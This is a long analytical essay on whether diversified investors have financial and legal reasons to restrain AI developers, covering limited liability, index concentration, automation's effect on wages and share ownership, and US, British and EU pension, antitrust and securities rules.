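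Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion. Releasing a model has a 90% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs other listed companies $400 billion. Even if a court orders the developer to pay for all the damage, the developer can pay only $50 billion. Its owners expect to gain $18 billion from success and lose $5 billion from an accident, so a founder with 20% of the shares expects to gain $2.6 billion overall. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company expects to lose $220 million, because it also owns shares in the companies that bear the uncompensated damage.

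If the accident would cost $4 trillion instead, the founder's expected gain is still $2.6 billion, while the fund's expected loss rises to $3.8 billion. Once the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, further damage does not change the founder's expected gain. A company worth trillions, such as Alphabet, has more to lose in court than a smaller developer, so liability should restrain it more.

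Venture funds also profit from big risks. A fund that puts equal amounts into ten start-ups triples its money if one returns 30 times the investment and the other nine fail, but only doubles it if all ten safely double in value. Venture funds therefore tend to prefer companies that aim for enormous success, though the funds' own investors are often pension funds and endowments with diversified portfolios.

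However, concentrated wealth can also make an owner more cautious. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to halve a company's value or raise it by 70%, with no effect on anyone else. An investor in a thousand companies would want each to take it, because the average gain is 10% and luck mostly evens out across so many companies. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company might refuse, since one loss followed by one win would leave only 85% of the fortune.

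A diversified investor may therefore want a founder to take more risk with the company but impose less risk on everyone else. AI developers often take both kinds of risk in a single decision. A rushed model could fail commercially, harm the public or do both. The founder may be the more careful owner when the main danger is to the company, but the diversified investor has the stronger financial reason to be careful when most of the damage would fall on others.

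Founders of AI companies may not fit either calculation well. Someone who loses half of $20 billion can still live as before, but may care a lot about losing control of the company or becoming known for a disaster. A founder can also fear for other people, or want to be the person who builds the technology. The founder would also die in a terminal catastrophe, and on Jones's account, a rich person should accept less risk of death than a poorer one for the same proportional gain. A founder who thinks rivals would cause the catastrophe anyway might still race them.

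A founder with a majority of the votes could delay a dangerous model even if every other shareholder wanted to release it, and could not lose the company to the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. Majority control would also protect a reckless founder, so diversified investors who buy shares in such a company are relying on the founder's judgement and have given up the power to correct it.

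### Whether an index fund is still diversified

Index funds own more of the AI industry than they used to, simply because its shares have become more valuable. Hera Hyeonseo Lee writes in ProMarket that the ten largest companies made up about 19% of the S&P 500 in 2015 and nearly 41% in 2025. Nearly all of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, have close links to AI. The index covers roughly four fifths of the American stock market by value, so the ten make up about a third of the whole market.

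In the invented market from the first section, conditions common to all companies moved returns by 10 points and each company's own luck moved its return by 30. Suppose a fund owns 500 companies but has 40% of its money split equally among ten of them. If the companies' luck is independent, the fund's idiosyncratic risk is about 4 points. But if all ten depend on AI to the same extent and share the same luck, they are effectively one bet, and that risk rises to about 12 points, more than the risk from the market as a whole.

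A fund that holds companies in proportion to their value owns the same fraction of every company, whether AI makes up 4% of the market or 40%. In either case, its test for opposing a harmful action by an AI developer is whether the action costs other companies more than the developer gains.

The more of a fund's money is in the largest companies, the more it could lose from restraint. If a slowdown reduced the value of the ten largest companies by 20%, a fund with 40% of its money in them would lose 8%. To make up the loss, the other companies would have to be worth about 13% more than without the slowdown. With 19% in the top ten, as in 2015, the fund would lose 3.8% and the others would need to be worth only 4.7% more. Investors may see AI shares fall immediately, while the benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened.

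Concentration gives the fund another reason to want AI developers to be careful. A serious accident at one developer could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. If this halved the value of the ten companies, the fund would lose 20% even if no other business was harmed. The developer that caused the accident would bear only part of that loss, so the fund has a financial reason to worry about the harm one developer's recklessness could do to its competitors. This is a clearer argument for better testing than for a long delay, which would hurt the same companies.

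Lee thinks these holdings also make regulation harder. Many American workers' retirement savings go into index funds by default, and no senator wants to tell those workers that a vote for regulation has reduced their savings. On this view, wide ownership can lead the public to defend the industry. However, voters may not connect a fall in share prices with one law, and those with small accounts may care more about their safety than about the loss.

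Lee suggests, among other things, an index that gives every company equal weight. An S&P 500 fund following such an index would hold only 2% of its money in the ten largest companies. For each dollar invested, it would own about a twentieth as much of those ten as an ordinary index fund does, and about 1.6 times as much of the others. If one of the ten gained a dollar from an action that cost companies outside the group more than about 3 cents, the fund would lose overall. But it would also have only a twentieth as many votes at the ten companies as an ordinary index fund, so it would have more financial reason to restrain them and less power to do so.

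### Bostrom's case for worldwide ownership

In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed a model he calls open global investment. Companies would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies. Each company's home government would regulate it, probably much more strictly than an ordinary business.

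Bostrom mainly compares a widely owned AI company with a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He thinks wide ownership would share the gains more broadly and use existing laws and markets. Other countries might be less hostile to a leading American developer if they owned part of it. He also describes a kind of double veto, in which either the company or the host government could stop a project, whereas a government project would need only the government's approval.

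Worldwide ownership of a developer fits the financial case for restraint in one respect, because more of the possible victims would also be owners, so owners would bear more of the damage. This would narrow the gap between a portfolio's losses and the world's, but people with no savings would still own nothing unless governments bought shares for them. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, reports an idea that would give American taxpayers such a stake but leave out people in other countries.

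A company can sell shares widely without spreading control, as Anthropic's listing shows. Anyone who can buy American stocks can now own part of the company, but the founders and the trust still choose its directors. Bostrom's model would restrain a developer through its owners only if the public's shares carried enough votes to influence its decisions. Otherwise the main check would be regulation, which a government could impose regardless of who owned the company.

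Another objection is that share sales can pay for the AI race. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a concurrent private sale, and plans to spend part of it on computing power. Governments could avoid funding a developer directly by buying only from existing shareholders, but if their purchases raised the share price, the developer could raise money more cheaply in its next round.

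Critics also dislike rewarding founders and early investors who they think made the world more dangerous. Wide ownership would legitimize those people's fortunes, since later buyers would have to pay them for their shares. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, as long as the rates did not approach confiscation. Such a tax would address the unfairness better than the danger, because an early investor who expects to keep even half of an enormous gain still has a strong reason to want the company to hurry.

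Insiders might also divert a company's value to themselves before public shareholders receive it. Bostrom points out that officials and charity executives misuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. The comparison matters less to someone who thinks nobody should build such a system yet. For that person, a share in the profits does not compensate for a risk they never agreed to take, and a vote is useful only if enough other shareholders would join them in stopping the project.

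## When owners gain from automation and the public loses

In the disasters discussed so far, a diversified portfolio usually loses money along with the public. But if AI replaces workers, the portfolio can gain from the public's losses, which gives a universal owner a financial reason to want the technology sooner. Bostrom's proposal would give more people a share of AI companies' profits, but anyone who lost more in wages than the shares paid would still be worse off.

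### How income moves from workers to owners

The labour share is the part of income that people receive for their work. Lee puts it at 54.4% for American businesses outside farming in the last quarter of 2025. Suppose the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. If automation raised total output by 12% and cut the labour share to 39%, workers' income would fall by about 20% and owners' income would rise by about 50%. If share prices followed owners' income, the stock market would also rise by about 50%.

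The labour share can fall without lowering pay. If output grew by 40% instead of 12%, a 39% share would leave workers with as much as before, while owners would have 87% more.

In the past, adding capital tended to raise wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain this with the example of hammers. When there are too few hands to use the hammers, hammers lose value and hands gain value. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But if robots can use the hammers, owners can keep adding robots and hammers without needing more workers. Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to go to capital eventually.

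Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a falling labour share need not reach zero. Unless machines can replace people perfectly, reaching zero would require investment to stay profitable forever, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes this harder, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and investors have to recover their cost. This is a good objection to Trammell and Patel's endpoint, but it makes little difference to an investor's incentives, since owners in the example above gained 50% even though workers kept 39% of income.

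### When wages fall and when they rise

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks that machines take over in order of difficulty. Because the economy needs some of every task, automation at first makes people's remaining tasks more valuable, and wages rise. Past a certain point, too many workers compete for the tasks that are left, and they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. Investment in more machines can reverse this, because the extra machine work makes human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation moves faster than investment.

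| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation continues much as it has for a century | Always some harder ones | Rise along with output |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five | None | Collapse, while output grows about ten times as fast |
| AI quickly takes over many tasks, then slows down | Many hard ones | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

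The 20-year and five-year timelines come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the table shows what would follow from certain assumptions, not what Korinek and Suh expect. They also find that shortages of minerals or other fixed resources would lower wages, and that reserving some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, could keep wages growing. Slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would give up a growing share of output. Workers and owners may therefore want AI to develop at different speeds, even if they fear a catastrophe equally.

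Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, computers can eventually do any kind of work, but computing power is limited, so a worker is worth up to the cost of the computing needed to replace them. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls to zero, but total wages never fall below their level before AI.

To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce as much as people did before AI. If they could produce more there than they add to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. In an efficient economy no such move can raise output, so their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as wages were before AI.

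The proof fails if the workers in the zone also need land, energy or machines, because they would have to compete with AI companies for them. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers depend on capital from the start. Restrepo thinks the exception is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. The exception still seems important to me, because hardly anybody works without a building or electricity.

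Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total wages. When AI takes over the last task for which a skill was scarce, pay for that skill drops, and the drop is sudden if a new algorithm makes the automation possible overnight. Building on earlier work with Daron Acemoglu, Restrepo notes that pay can also fall when automation makes the economy only slightly more productive. An AI system that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces may therefore be worse for them than a far more productive one, because it creates little new wealth to raise demand for their other skills.

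### What has happened to jobs and pay

Lee says the labour share has been falling for decades, which means that much of the decline came before AI could do office work. Lee also says that Wall Street analysts openly expect AI to cut labour costs. This is evidence of what investors expect, but not of what has happened to workers.

Household stock portfolios grew by 18% in 2025, to $67.8 trillion, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose by 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, though it fell for Black and Asian families. Mean income fell by 6% because families at the top earned less, so income inequality decreased slightly. But the survey's measure of income excludes gains on shares that families haven't sold, which is how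 many rich people gain most from a strong market.

The job market weakened a little in 2025. In a separate survey that October, the Federal Reserve found more people worried about finding or keeping a job, slightly more layoffs, and fewer people quitting or changing jobs, though it still described the labour market as solid. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI on employment. They are consistent with owners gaining more than workers, but they do not yet show the large fall in wages that some of the models predict.

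### Who owns the shares

The richest 10% of American households own about 87% of household stock wealth, Axios reports. The poorest half own 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series for early 2026. The Fed's category includes shares in private corporations, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts*, but excludes workplace retirement accounts. The money in those accounts is much less concentrated. The richest 1% hold about 12% of it, according to the Fed's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* series.

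In 2025, 56% of families owned some stock, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Many of them own little. Among stock-owning families in the bottom half by income, the median holding was $12,600 in 2022 (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*).

Trammell and Patel, relying on the economist Thomas Piketty, write that wealth has been more concentrated than income in every time and place on record, not just in the United States. Automation could be especially bad for poor countries. They have been catching up by combining their plentiful labour with imported machines and know-how, but this strategy stops helping once machines don't need workers. Most people in those countries would also own very few of the shares that gained value.

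### Two households

A household that earns $60,000 a year and has $100,000 in an index fund would gain $50,000 on its shares if the market rose by 50%. If its pay also fell by 20%, it would lose $12,000 a year in wages. Over 25 years, discounted at 5% a year, the lost wages are worth about $169,000 today, so the household would be about $119,000 worse off. A second household that lives on $5 million of shares and has no wages to lose would gain $2.5 million.

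The first household would need about $338,000 in shares to break even. If it had only $12,600, a pay cut of less than 1% would cancel its gain. Age also makes a large difference. Someone five years from retirement would lose about $52,000 in wages, about as much as the $100,000 of shares would gain. Someone with 40 years left to work would lose about $206,000. Young people also have less wealth to fall back on. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that stock gains helped families headed by someone 75 or older become the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families' wealth fell.

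Suppose an index fund has ten clients like the first household and one like the second. Their combined savings grow from $6 million to $9 million, so the fund manager can report a 50% return even though ten of the eleven clients are poorer. The same could happen to a pension fund whose members are workers. Hart and Zingales would ask the clients what they want, and the ten could vote to protect their jobs. But if votes were allocated by shares, the ten would have only a sixth of the votes.

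The transfer from workers can also make a fund more willing to accept a risk of disaster. In the earlier example of an early release, a $20 billion gain to the AI developer's customers tripled how much risk of a financial crisis a fund should accept. The fund benefits equally whether that gain comes from better products or lower wages, but a gain from lower wages is an equal loss to the customers' workers.

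### AI shares as insurance against job loss

Workers who fear being replaced could insure themselves by buying shares in the companies that might replace them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) studies this strategy. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a short outline and had AI agents produce most of the paper from it.

In Chen's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so their consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by only 20%. Because AI shares pay best when their owners are short of money, investors will pay extra for them as insurance. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends. A chance of extinction reduces this premium, because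 the shares are useless as insurance if nobody survives to collect the dividends.

If share prices and dividends both tripled, the household with $100,000 could cover its $169,000 loss by holding about $77,000 of AI shares. But three quarters of its savings would then be in one industry. It would also have paid a high price for the shares, so its returns would suffer if the advance never came. A household with $12,600 could cover only about a sixth of the loss, even if it put everything into AI. The household with $5 million has no wages to lose, and it already owns far more of these protective shares than the other two households. The people who would be hurt most by losing their wages can afford the least protection, because low pay leaves them little to invest.

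The public also cannot buy some of the capital that would gain most, including founders' stakes and companies that nobody has started yet. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They gave xAI as an example of a company that ordinary savers could not buy, but it has since become part of a listed company. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly too, though people who bought at the listing missed the gains that earlier investors had made.

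Lee sees workers' AI holdings as a trap, because the workers most likely to lose routine office jobs often depend most on their retirement accounts, and those accounts do better if AI replaces the workers. Chen thinks the same link makes the shares useful as insurance. I think the size of the holding matters more than which description is used. An account that covers most of a worker's lost wages is good insurance, but one that covers a sixth gives the worker little reason to welcome automation.

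Chen's model also explains why people might reasonably oppose AI that would probably make them richer, if they cannot insure against the less likely case in which it makes them much poorer. Chen notes that this result holds only if the model leaves out the chance of extinction. Wealthy shareholders are better insured, so the investors with the most votes have the least reason to slow AI down for the sake of jobs.

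### Whether the harm would come back to owners

A defender of portfolio primacy can reply that investors would not stay rich for long in a country full of people without incomes. Unemployed customers would buy less, voters would raise taxes, and desperate people might riot or seize property. An investor who looked far enough ahead would therefore want to protect workers too.

The argument about customers treats lost wages as an externality between companies. Suppose a company saves $100 by replacing a worker, who then spends $90 less, and the businesses that served the worker lose $30 of profit. A fund that owns all of these companies is still $70 ahead. If many companies did this at once, the fall in spending could cause a recession in which the fund loses money. But owners could replace workers as buyers by spending their profits on luxuries or more machines, so weak demand is more convincing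 as a threat during a sudden change than as a permanent limit on profits.

Taxation could compensate workers and still leave owners with a gain from automation. In the first example, workers lose about $11 for every $23 that owners gain. A tax of 47% on the owners' extra income would restore workers' pay and leave owners 26% richer than before. But owners who expected such a tax would have no financial reason to slow automation.

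Governments may also find the tax hard to collect. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But investors could move capital away faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, sends all new investment to the other. The investor would have twice as much in the lower-tax country after about a decade at a 5% return, but after only a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes on capital. Albrecht objects that as long as companies still need workers, taxing capital would lower wages by reducing the investment that makes workers productive. Chen is more optimistic, because explosive growth could pay for generous support even if governments wasted much of the money.

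Expropriation would hurt owners more than a tax. After a 50% rise, the household with $5 million would have $7.5 million. On average, it would lose from automation only if the chance of losing everything were more than one in three. Few people would accept anything near that risk to their whole fortune, so even a small chance of expropriation could make rich owners support some redistribution.

Owners might instead rely on force. Trammell and Patel point out that a government or ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support. They also note that AI may help more people do enormous damage, for example with engineered pathogens, which would make it dangerous to leave many people with nothing. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that AI could do everything while property law stayed the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes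 Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. If he is right, shareholders should worry that no one will respect their claims on AI companies, but that gives them more reason to care about who controls the systems than about wages.

All of these threats are more plausible after sudden mass unemployment than after a slow decline in workers' share of income. In the United States that share has been falling for decades, and shareholders have kept their property and most of the gains.

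## Whether fund managers may lawfully act for the whole portfolio

American law gives pension funds little freedom to vote against companies because they are replacing the funds' members with AI. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most private employers' plans, requires the people who run a plan to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits to its members. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" means financial benefits, such as retirement income. Those who run a plan may therefore vote its shares to protect members' pensions, but not to protect members' wages if that would reduce their pensions.

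Portfolio primacy seems to suit fund managers much better than company directors, because the Meta case confirmed that directors serve one company, while fund managers serve clients who often own shares across the whole market. Fund managers' duties affect most votes at American companies, because institutions own about 70% of American shares by value, up from 6% in 1950, according to Sharfman (2023).

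### American pension law

ERISA imposes a duty of loyalty, which concerns why a plan's managers make a decision, and a duty of prudence, which concerns how carefully they make it. If managers back a delay at an AI developer to save strangers' lives, expecting it to cost members money, they breach the duty of loyalty, however carefully they studied the risk. Backing the same delay to protect members' returns meets that duty, but it is imprudent if the managers never investigated whether the delay would help.

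The Labor Department enforces ERISA, and its rules on environmental and social goals have changed with the party in power. In 2020 it told plans to base decisions on "pecuniary" factors, meaning those that affect risk or return. In 2022 it replaced that rule with one that said climate change could be such a factor. In May 2025 it told a federal appeals court that it would stop defending the 2022 rule and write a new one. Both the 2020 and 2022 rules forbade plans to sacrifice returns for other goals. A portfolio argument for restraint could pass under either, since it rests on restraint improving the portfolio's returns, but a hostile regulator would demand better evidence.

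*Spence v. American Airlines* shows what can happen to an employer that does not ask for that evidence. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline over its retirement plan, which used index funds managed by BlackRock. The trial concerned how BlackRock voted the plan's shares. In January 2025, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the airline had disloyally let BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence the plan, partly because BlackRock was also a large investor in the airline. He found no breach of prudence, because the airline had supervised its managers much as other large employers do. In September he awarded no damages, since the employees had not proved a loss, but he ordered the airline to keep non-financial aims out of the plan's voting.

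A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but employers now have a reason to avoid any manager who casts unusual votes, including votes for slower AI development, however strong the financial case for those votes.

Investors outside pension plans can agree to a broader aim, even though the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 also makes their managers fiduciaries. They can, for example, buy a fund with the kind of fixed voting policy that Hart and Zingales suggest. An employer cannot avoid ERISA's requirements by writing such a policy into its retirement plan.

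### Britain and the European Union

British law gives members' moral views slightly more weight. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, concluded in 2014 that pension trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. Hart and Zingales would welcome the first condition. Under the second, trustees could support a delay that cost members 0.01% of their savings, but probably not one that cost 10%, even if most members wanted it.

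The Financial Markets Law Committee, which studies legal uncertainty in finance, argued in a 2024 paper on pension trustees and climate change that climate risk is often a financial matter. It added that trustees may consider this risk even when they cannot put reliable numbers on it. The same reasoning would help trustees worried about AI, since reliable numbers on AI risk are even scarcer. In 2025 the British government promised legislation that would let it issue statutory guidance on what trustees may consider.

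The European Union's 2016 directive on workplace pensions requires member states to let funds consider "the potential long-term impact of investment decisions" on environmental, social and governance factors. This wording covers the effects of a fund's investments on the world, as well as outside effects on the investments themselves. But funds must still invest in the best long-term interests of their members as a whole, so they cannot ignore returns when they consider harm.

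### Tallarita's fiduciary deadlock

These rules are easier to follow when a manager runs one portfolio, but the largest managers run dozens of funds with different holdings. Tallarita (2023), in *Fiduciary Deadlock*, uses an emissions cut at ExxonMobil to show how a manager's duties to these funds conflict.

If the cut would hurt Exxon but help the market as a whole, everyone with the power to order it owes a duty to someone who would lose from it. Kahan and Rock pointed out that an asset manager is not allowed to use its energy funds' votes to enrich its broad index funds. If the cut won enough votes anyway, the request would go to Exxon's directors, whose duties are to Exxon. And if the diversified investors had the power to force the directors to agree, a court might treat them as controlling shareholders, who are not allowed to enrich themselves at the expense of the minority, in this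 case the people who owned only Exxon.

To see how much funds would disagree, Tallarita took the 20 index funds run by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street with the largest stakes in Exxon. Together they owned 13.6% of the company. He imagined an emissions cut that took $1 trillion from the value of oil companies and added $1.2 trillion to the value of all others. He spread both effects across the 11,512 companies in the funds in proportion to their size, so each oil company lost about 16.8% and each other company gained about 1.1%. The results for two State Street funds were as follows:

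| Fund | Invested in oil companies | Invested in other companies | Loss on oil | Gain on the rest | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 fund | $11.3 billion | $399.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion | +$2.6 billion |
| Energy fund | $25.3 billion | none | $4.2 billion | none | −$4.2 billion |

The energy fund is about a sixteenth the size of the other fund but loses more than the other gains, because the losses fall on 307 companies and the gains are spread over thousands. State Street's funds in the sample lost money overall, though the market gained $200 billion. BlackRock's and Vanguard's funds gained overall, but each firm had an energy fund that lost money, and funds that favoured high-dividend companies also lost money.

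These results depend on how the benefits are divided among companies. Small companies find it harder to adapt to climate change, so they may gain proportionally more from avoiding it. When Tallarita assumed that a company's gain rose only with the square root of its size, most of the 20 funds lost money, because they mainly own very large companies.

A manager could follow the law by voting each fund's shares separately, for the cut in one fund and against it in another. In practice, one central office usually decides how all the funds vote. Condon sees this as an advantage because the office can weigh the gains against the losses. She found that regulators had punished conflicted voting only once, in 2009. Tallarita expects investors to be stricter than regulators. If a manager openly sacrificed energy companies, investors in its energy funds would move their money elsewhere, and some might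 sue.

He concludes that the only way out of the deadlock is to give up the central idea of portfolio primacy, that a company should accept losses for the sake of other companies. This conclusion is fair for open sacrifices but less convincing for modest ones, since votes can be split and the business judgment rule gives directors room to agree. The fund managers are also unlikely to become controlling shareholders. Under Delaware's 2025 law, an investor without a majority counts as one only if it has at least a third of the votes and power over the company's management, and all the funds of the three managers together held 16.6% of Exxon.

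### A technology fund and a broad fund

The same conflict would arise over AI. Suppose a delay at a leading developer would also slow its suppliers and partners, lowering the value of AI companies by 5%, while a smaller risk of disaster would raise the value of all other companies by 4%. One manager runs both of these funds:

| Fund | Invested in AI companies | Invested in other companies | Loss on AI | Gain on the rest | Net result |
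| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad fund | $200 billion | $300 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion | +$2 billion |
| Technology fund | $90 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.4 billion | −$4.1 billion |

The manager should vote the broad fund's shares for the delay and the technology fund's shares against it. If the broad fund owned $40 billion of the developer and the technology fund $20 billion, the technology fund's votes would cancel half of the broad fund's. A manager who instead voted all the shares according to the two funds' combined interests would oppose the delay, and investors in the broad fund would have a complaint.

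Many people probably own both funds, and they might prefer a single vote based on everything they hold. But the manager seldom knows what else its clients own, and someone who buys a technology fund has chosen to bet on technology.

The conflict between the funds narrows if the danger is extinction, because both would then lose everything. The delay costs the broad fund 2% of its value and the technology fund 4.5%. If its only benefit were to cut the chance of extinction by three percentage points, a risk-neutral manager would still vote the broad fund's shares for the delay and the technology fund's shares against it. If it cut the chance by five points, both funds should vote in favour.

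### When investors look like the organizers of a cartel

One developer's delay does much less good than a delay by all of them, so investors have a reason to approach several developers at once. Doing so could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, even unwritten or unspoken ones. If an investor told three developers that each should slow down because the others would, and all three did, a court could find that the investor had organized a cartel.

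Good intentions would be a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on how to test AI models would be easier to defend than an agreement to build them more slowly, because developers could still compete on everything else.

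*Texas v. BlackRock* is the main test of how these laws apply to investors. In November 2024, eleven states, led by Texas, accused BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using their shares in competing coal companies to cut coal production. Two more states joined later. The states relied on the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act. The Clayton Act restricts buying or using shares to reduce competition but exempts passive investors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the states (Kelley Drye, *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

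On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. He had to assume the states' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the managers had broken the law. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarizes his reasons. The managers had joined climate groups at about the same time, made public commitments and voted against directors at coal companies. Coal output had fallen and prices had risen in some markets between 2019 and 2022. He also counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign of a possible agreement, and he refused at that stage to treat them as passive.

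Two of his points bear directly on AI. The votes he cited were about disclosure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), so even a mild request can become evidence if several investors make it together. The states also alleged that the managers wanted coal companies to reveal their future output, which would help rivals coordinate. Asking AI developers to publish their release dates carries more of that danger than asking them to publish their safety tests, which carries little.

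The ruling also makes portfolio primacy a risky defense. A manager accused of disloyalty to its clients can answer that slower AI development would benefit everything the clients own. In an antitrust case, the states could use that answer as evidence of a motive, because an investor who owns all the competitors also gains when they compete less.

Vanguard settled in February 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database, it admitted no wrongdoing, paid $29.5 million and promised that for five years it would vote only to seek the best long-term returns for investors "in each fund". That wording rules out sacrificing one fund's returns for another's, so Vanguard has in effect given up portfolio primacy for its American funds. It will also leave PRI, and it may not threaten to sell a company's shares to make the company act.

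BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the suit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss part of it, and the states replied in April. The Democrat Nathan Johnson won the November election for Texas attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*, and will soon take over the office that leads the suit. He could withdraw Texas, but he could not end the case for the other states.

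### When talking to a company counts as seeking control

Securities law imposes a separate limit. In the United States, an investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors who do not seek to change or influence control of the company can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must file Schedule 13D, which requires them to disclose their plans. The largest index managers own more than 5% of many companies, so having to file Schedule 13D would mean far more work and legal risk for them.

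Under SEC staff guidance from February 2025, a manager can tell a company what it thinks and how its views affect its votes. But it may be trying to influence control if it pressures the company to adopt a particular policy, for example by supporting directors only if the company does so. Telling an AI firm that it worries about untested models would normally be safe, while threatening to vote against directors unless the firm delays a model might not be.

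Investors who agree to vote together also count as a single "group", and must file Schedule 13D if their combined stake is more than 5%. On October 7, 2026, the SEC published the results of an investigation into Climate Action 100+, a coalition that had drawn its members' attention to Exxon's contested 2021 board election. Engine No. 1, a small fund, won three seats in that election with some support from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* that the SEC will not charge the three managers. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* that the SEC addressed its warning to state pension funds as well.

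Hunter (2026) explains the SEC's reasoning in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*. Investors do not become a group merely by voting the same way. But if a coalition singles out an election, its members vote alike and some of them lobby the others, that could be evidence of an agreement. A member's statement that it votes independently counts only if it behaves that way. Just joining a coalition that seeks specific policies at specific companies can put an investor's use of the short form at risk. An investor coalition on AI safety that named a few developers and told them what to do would fit that description well.

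The SEC's position is not entirely consistent. Under staff guidance issued in September 2026, investors do not lose the right to file the short form simply by joining discussions that a company requests about upcoming votes. Hunter nevertheless expects managers to become more guarded, even in meetings that companies request.

### Reducing systematic risk as ordinary prudence

The best legal defence of portfolio-wide voting comes from trust law. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most American states have adopted, each investment is judged by its role in the whole portfolio, so a trustee may hold a risky share if the rest of the portfolio is safe. Gordon's systematic stewardship, which trades a slightly lower return for less risk, extends that idea from choosing shares to voting them.

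Changing what a fund owns is certain to change its risk, whereas a vote helps only if it affects what the company does. Prudence therefore limits what a manager should spend on trying to influence a company. If a company's harmful action would cost an index fund $50 million, a campaign with a 2% chance of stopping it is worth $1 million to the fund, so a prudent manager could spend up to that amount. Voting costs very little, so it is easy to justify even when it is unlikely to succeed.

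The duty of loyalty is harder to satisfy when managers have mixed motives. The law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff argued in 2020 that, under ERISA's strict wording, a fiduciary's only motive must be the members' financial benefit. On their view, a manager who supports a delay partly to save lives is in breach even if the delay also makes members richer. A fund manager who openly makes both the moral and the financial argument could therefore help a plaintiff prove disloyalty.

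The table applies these American rules to some things a fund manager might do about AI. The judgements are estimates, because no court has ruled on investors who tried to slow AI development.

| Action | Legal position | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding alone how to vote each fund's shares, for that fund's returns | Looks safe | Fits the duty to each fund's investors and involves no agreement |
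| Asking one developer to publish its safety tests | Looks safe | Can help the developer itself and leaves output alone |
| Joining other investors to ask Congress for a speed limit | Looks safe under antitrust law | The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even by competitors |
| Voting all funds' shares for a delay that hurts some of them | Doubtful | May be disloyal to investors in the funds that lose |
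| Making support for directors depend on a delay | Doubtful | Lawful in itself, but may require Schedule 13D |
| Joining a coalition that recommends votes at named developers | Doubtful | May create a group or suggest an antitrust agreement |
| Costing an ERISA plan's members money to protect the public | Barred | Breaches the duty of loyalty |
| Arranging for rival developers to slow down together without a law | Probably barred | Likely to restrain trade |

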